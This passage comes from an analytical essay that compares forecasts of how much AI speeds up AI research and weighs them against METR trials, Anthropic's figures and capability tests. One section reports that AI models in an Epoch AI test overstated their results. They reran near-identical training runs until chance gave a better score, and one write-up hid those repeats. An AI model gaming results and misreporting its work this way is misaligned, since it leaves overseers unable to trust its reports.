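In each of these models, AI saves more time when the end point is harder to reach, because it speeds up the extra research too. In Kwa's model, the saving is four months when AI can do 94% of research tasks and nine months at 99%. In the toy version of Davidson's model, it is 2.4 years at 60% of tasks, 5.8 years at 90% and 7.2 years at 100%. If full automation required one more year of unaided progress after Greenblatt's superhuman coder, AI would save at least 0.7 of that year.

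The answer also depends on which tasks are counted. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and chip research. In many of the simulations, research is easier to automate than other work, so AI automates 20% of research tasks early and then takes longer to reach 100%.

Defining "off" as freezing AI's help instead of removing it has a smaller effect, lowering Greenblatt's figure by about three months and Kwa's by about one.

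### Davidson's six years and the recent one to two

The length of the wait accounts for a large part of the difference. Davidson's result is 5.4 years larger than Greenblatt's. Starting from Greenblatt's result, lengthening the wait from five years to 12 adds 2.2 years, and then raising the share of it saved adds 3.3. In the opposite order, raising the share adds 1.4 years and lengthening the wait adds 4.1.

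Davidson's wait is long because the gap is wide and because the model, built in 2023, assumes slow growth in effective compute. Using the faster growth that Epoch AI later found cuts the time AI saves to about two years, which removes most of the disagreement with Greenblatt. Davidson's own sensitivity analysis supports this explanation. The training needed for full automation has the largest effect on takeoff length, followed by the effective compute gap and then by how much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel.

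Davidson's model differs from Kwa's and from the AI Futures Model mainly in how much research benefits from extra labour. Faster growth does not make Davidson's model agree with the other two, which save only a year or so despite fairly long waits of seven or eight years.

The rest of the larger share is hard to divide up because the differences behind it affect one another. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up chips and spending as well as software, labour is worth more, and the count of years starts later and ends at a harder milestone. For example, AI that raises spending on chips also provides more experiment compute, which makes extra labour more useful. Separating these differences would require running all the models with the same growth in compute and staff, the same end point and AI's help frozen on the same date. Nobody has done this, and for GATE there is not even one pair of runs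 to start from.

### Whether different end points can be compared

One could object that the comparison is meaningless, because an AI that replaces programmers is different from an AI that can do every cognitive job, and there is no reason partial automation should bring both forward by the same number of years. Dividing the years saved by the length of the wait does not solve the problem, since AI saves the largest share of time in the last part of the wait.

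The objection is right about the totals. The estimates, which range from nine months to seven years, are of different quantities, so their average would not describe any particular event, and Greenblatt and Davidson could both be correct.

But the end points cannot explain the pattern on their own. If they did, partial automation would save the most time in the models with the hardest end points. Kwa's model ends with AI that can do 99% of all AI research, which is more capable than the AI at the end of Greenblatt's, which has only mastered coding. Yet partial automation saves half as much time in Kwa's model as in Greenblatt's. In the original AI 2027 model, it saved almost three times as much as in Greenblatt's, with the same end point and the same distance to cover.

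The objection doesn't undermine the effects of single assumptions either, because each effect is measured by changing one assumption and comparing the results within the same model. A longer wait, an earlier speed-up, more weight on labour and a slowdown after the feedback-on run has finished all increase the number of years saved, whatever the end point. The sizes of these effects are less consistent across models. For example, doubling the distance doubles the saving in Greenblatt's equation, but adds much less once the drag from diminishing returns is included.

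## What has been measured about AI's effect on AI research

Every model of AI research requires an estimate of how much AI helps today, which is its easiest assumption to check. Until late 2025, most of the evidence came from programmers outside the AI companies. METR has since also done an assessment inside Anthropic, and its results suggest a larger speed-up than the 2026 figure in most of the models.

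### Trials with software developers

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had saved them time.

METR (2026) then reported on a larger trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits needed 4% less time (interval 15% less to 9% more).

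METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several AI agents at once could not time their tasks reliably. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data by the blogger TFD (2026), estimates an average speed-up of 6%, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

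In Greenblatt's conversion, an 18% cut in time makes overall progress about 1.05 times as fast, and a 4% cut makes it 1.01 times as fast. His equation starts at 1.05x, so it fits the trials reasonably well if METR's figures are somewhat too low.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to shorten the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model extra training. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

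This compares a newer AI with an older one, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. But the task has an exact score, which suits AI, and most research has no such score. If all research work had become 1.8 times as fast, overall progress would be 1.25 times as fast under Greenblatt's revised formula.

### What people report about their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of AI's effect on the value of their work were lower, between 1.4x and 2x depending on the question's wording. METR considers value the better guide to a person's contribution to AI research. Speed exaggerates the gain when people use AI for tasks that would not be worth doing without it, such as building a nonessential interactive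 dashboard.

Greenblatt's revised formula turns a gain of 1.4x to 2x into 1.14x to 1.31x for overall progress. A threefold gain would give 1.55x.

Even the value figures may well be too high. Developers in the 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to reply.

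Surveys inside Anthropic have the same problem. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. A later poll of 130 employees gave a fourfold gain, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high, according to the website Tokenfeed. Cotra notes that by November staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models. Under the formula, 12x would correspond to 2.9x for overall progress, well above METR's central estimate of Anthropic's actual pace.

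### Shares of code and tasks

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In a separate post, it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It based that estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up progress. A share of code leaves out the time people spend deciding what to build, checking the result and waiting for experiments, and it counts useless code the same as useful code. The 90% figure could correspond to very different speed-ups, depending on how engineers spent their time before and how long they now spend checking. The table uses Greenblatt's 2025 conversion and assumes that AI writes its share instantly.

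| Assumption about engineers' work | Engineering speed-up | Progress speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Checking AI's code takes as long as writing it would have | 1x | 1x |
| Coding was half the work, and checking takes half as long as all the coding did | 1.25x | 1.05x to 1.06x |
| Coding was half the work, and AI's code needs no checking | 1.8x | 1.16x to 1.19x |
| Coding was all the work, and AI's code needs no checking | 10x | 1.9x to 2.1x |

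The amount of code is no better as a measure of research speed. Anthropic's filing reported daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level, but that does not imply that research is 45 times as fast.

Kwa worked through an earlier version of this puzzle, when Anthropic's code output per engineer had risen about eightfold. If engineers spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. So AI must have sped up the other work too, or engineers must be producing code that matters less. A reader of Kwa's post described the second possibility from experience, saying that when writing code takes less time, a company can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

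Epoch AI found a milder trend at OpenAI in the public code for its programming agent Codex. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each change made by 41 core contributors. The share of days on which one person produced more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 1% in the last quarter of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

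The 26% figure looks more like the share of tasks in Kwa's model, but it uses a stricter standard. Kwa assumed AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026. A month later, Anthropic put the share that Claude led at under 1%. If AI did 26% of the tasks and nobody had to wait for it, effective labour would be 1.35 times as large. Overall progress would then be 1.06 to 1.12 times as fast, depending on whether the extra labour is equivalent to more staff or faster staff. This estimate ignores AI's help with the other 74% of tasks, which is probably substantial.

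### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closest to directly measuring the progress speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. The team examined training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

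The main public result is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

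METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it speeds up progress by about 1.7x, which Lifland and colleagues also inferred. Applying the same share to the wider range gives a speed-up of 1.1x to 2.5x, and applying it with other companies' models included gives 1.3x.

The estimate of AI's share of the acceleration is harder to trust than the estimate of the acceleration itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Growth in experiment compute remains a possible cause, and Tadepalli thinks it contributed more than AI did. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks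 with clear answers, which are the easiest for companies to train their models on.

Anthropic's statements were slightly more cautious. Its August risk report said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November the company was telling investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as a doubling of overall progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already reached that threshold.

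### How the models compare

The table compares the 1.7x estimate with what the models imply for November 2026. Except for Greenblatt's, the model figures are hand calculations from the published equations, using middle or median settings.

| Model or estimate | Progress speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 settings | about 1.05x |
| Kwa | about 1.1x |
| Greenblatt | 1.14x |
| AI 2027 model, coding error corrected | about 1.2x |
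| AI 2027 model, as published | about 1.8x |
| Estimate for Anthropic | about 1.7x (1.1x to 2.5x) |

Kwa's figure looks low compared with his assumption that AI multiplied labour by 1.33 to 2 in January 2026. By November the multiplier in his model is about 2.3, but because the exponent on labour is small, research is only 1.2 times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by even less.

The evidence therefore suggests that AI's help with AI research rose earlier than Greenblatt, Kwa and the AI Futures Project assumed, though their figures are still consistent with the bottom of the range. The AI 2027 model comes closest to the evidence, but only because of its coding error.

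A higher speed-up today isn't enough to determine how many years AI will save. Full automation may be closer than expected, or AI may have begun to help earlier while the total progress needed is unchanged. Suppose the speed-up is 1.7x now and will be 3.6x when a superhuman coder arrives. If AI has simply moved further along Greenblatt's curve, the remaining progress would take about 20 months without AI, and AI's help from now on saves 11 of those months. If the remaining progress would take five years without AI, its help saves 2.9 years.

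### Research that AI still does badly

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed AI researchers, who expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Two tests from 2026 support that expectation.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate credits for chips to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

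The agents managed all of the engineering. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who gave a prediction beforehand had expected this work to go wrong. The agents' first ideas also resembled those of the original researchers. But they dropped ideas after small, weak experiments and rarely returned to them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

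Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, so the result isn't limited to one model.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether AI could invent a useful training method. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked for a method that would beat a strong existing one. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

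Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats. A person would therefore have to check all their work, which uses up some of the time that AI saves. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it, so they also had difficulty carrying out an idea.

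AI does much better when it can measure its own success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and used benchmarks to score each attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

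These failures matter more if much of AI progress comes from open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it does. If companies advance mostly by improving measurable scores, AI could speed up progress a great deal while still failing tests like theirs. This would explain how Anthropic could be moving much faster with models that can't write an acceptable paper.

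The failures also weaken some forecasts more than others. They largely leave the dates for an automated coder unchanged, because a system could replace a company's programmers without being able to choose a good research question. They matter much more for Kwa's forecast, which is for automating 99% of AI research. Judgement may be improving too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an internal Anthropic experiment, Claude matched a human researcher's choice of next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These were single steps in projects that people had already chosen.

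### Labour against experiment compute

The value of extra labour when chips are scarce has a large effect on the number of years saved, and it is where the evidence is weakest. Economists usually estimate how well one input replaces another from the way companies respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy more compute per researcher, and the size of the response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ:

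compute per researcher ∝ (salary / price of compute)^σ

When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute. When σ is close to 0, extra labour is almost useless without more compute. Kwa's equation assumes that σ is exactly 1, and the AI Futures Model's median setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.87.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers in 2025 depending on whether they counted compute itself or the number of experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries, and companies respond by using 30 times as much of it per researcher. Counting compute gives a σ of about 1.5, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes. But suppose useful experiments have to keep pace with the largest models and so need 30 times as much compute each. Each researcher then runs only as many experiments as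 before, even though an experiment now costs three times as much relative to salaries, so σ is 0. Which σ is right depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models, so better data on spending would not settle the question.

The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the strictest view, that experiment compute alone determines algorithmic progress. If that view were right, AI labour could not have made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Both points are much weaker if growth in experiment compute caused the acceleration.

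Even if AI's labour caused all of the 1.7x, this would not reveal how much labour is worth. With software accounting for two thirds of progress, research itself would have to go about twice as fast. The exponent on labour speed then depends on which estimate of researchers' gains is right:

| Estimate of labour speed-up at Anthropic | Exponent needed for 1.7x overall |
|---|---|
| 2.5x (Kwa, coding agents only, July 2026) | 0.78 |
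| 4x (staff poll) | 0.52 |
| 12x (informal staff reports, November 2026) | 0.29 |

Greenblatt's revised exponent of 0.55 and the middle of Kwa's range (equivalent to about 0.42) both lie within these limits. The estimates come from different months. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns, which would raise the labour speed-up needed.

### Returns to software research

Estimates of diminishing returns usually divide how much extra effort speeds up research by how quickly further improvements become harder. A ratio above 1 means doubling all research inputs eventually more than doubles efficiency. GATE's default for software is 1.25. Kwa's middle values imply about 1.4, and the ends of his ranges imply values from 0.8 to 3.3.

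*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. A year of fast progress is weak evidence about this, though, because AI's help was growing quickly over the same period and could have hidden diminishing returns. In Kwa's model, at least, this uncertainty affects the date of full automation much more than the number of years that partial automation saves.

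### Measurements that would narrow the range

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, its effect on progress and people's ability to oversee it. Several of them correspond to quantities in the models:

| Proposed metric | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given benchmark score | Pace of software progress |
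| Researchers' time by activity, from tracking software | Share of tasks still left to people |
| Trials of AI alone, people alone and both together | Labour speed-up, and whether people still add anything |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Weight of labour against compute |
| Division of compute between research activities | Experiment compute, and compute used to run AI workers |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Growth in human labour |

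Companies could report headcount, compute use and spending fairly easily, since they already have the numbers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures and publish industry totals. Time tracking would take more work and raises privacy concerns. Spending shares need careful interpretation because AI workers also use compute. If compute's share rises, AI could be replacing people or experiments could be getting more expensive. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how compute is divided between activities.

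METR's proposals focus on the labour speed-up. In its trials, METR could pay people more to work without AI for a short, intense period, or assign each developer to use AI for all of their work or none of it. For surveys inside AI companies, it recommends asking managers about the value of their employees' work. It would also like to pay some people to give up AI for a month, which would be a more reliable measure of how much they value AI than a hypothetical question.

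These measurements would tell us more about AI's current effect on research than about how far away full automation is. Capability tests are meant to measure that distance, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve. Ho (2026) proposes another way to track research automation in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, named after the US government's database of the tasks that make up each occupation. With a similar list for AI research and regular checks on which tasks people still do, the models could use a measured share of automated tasks instead of a guess.
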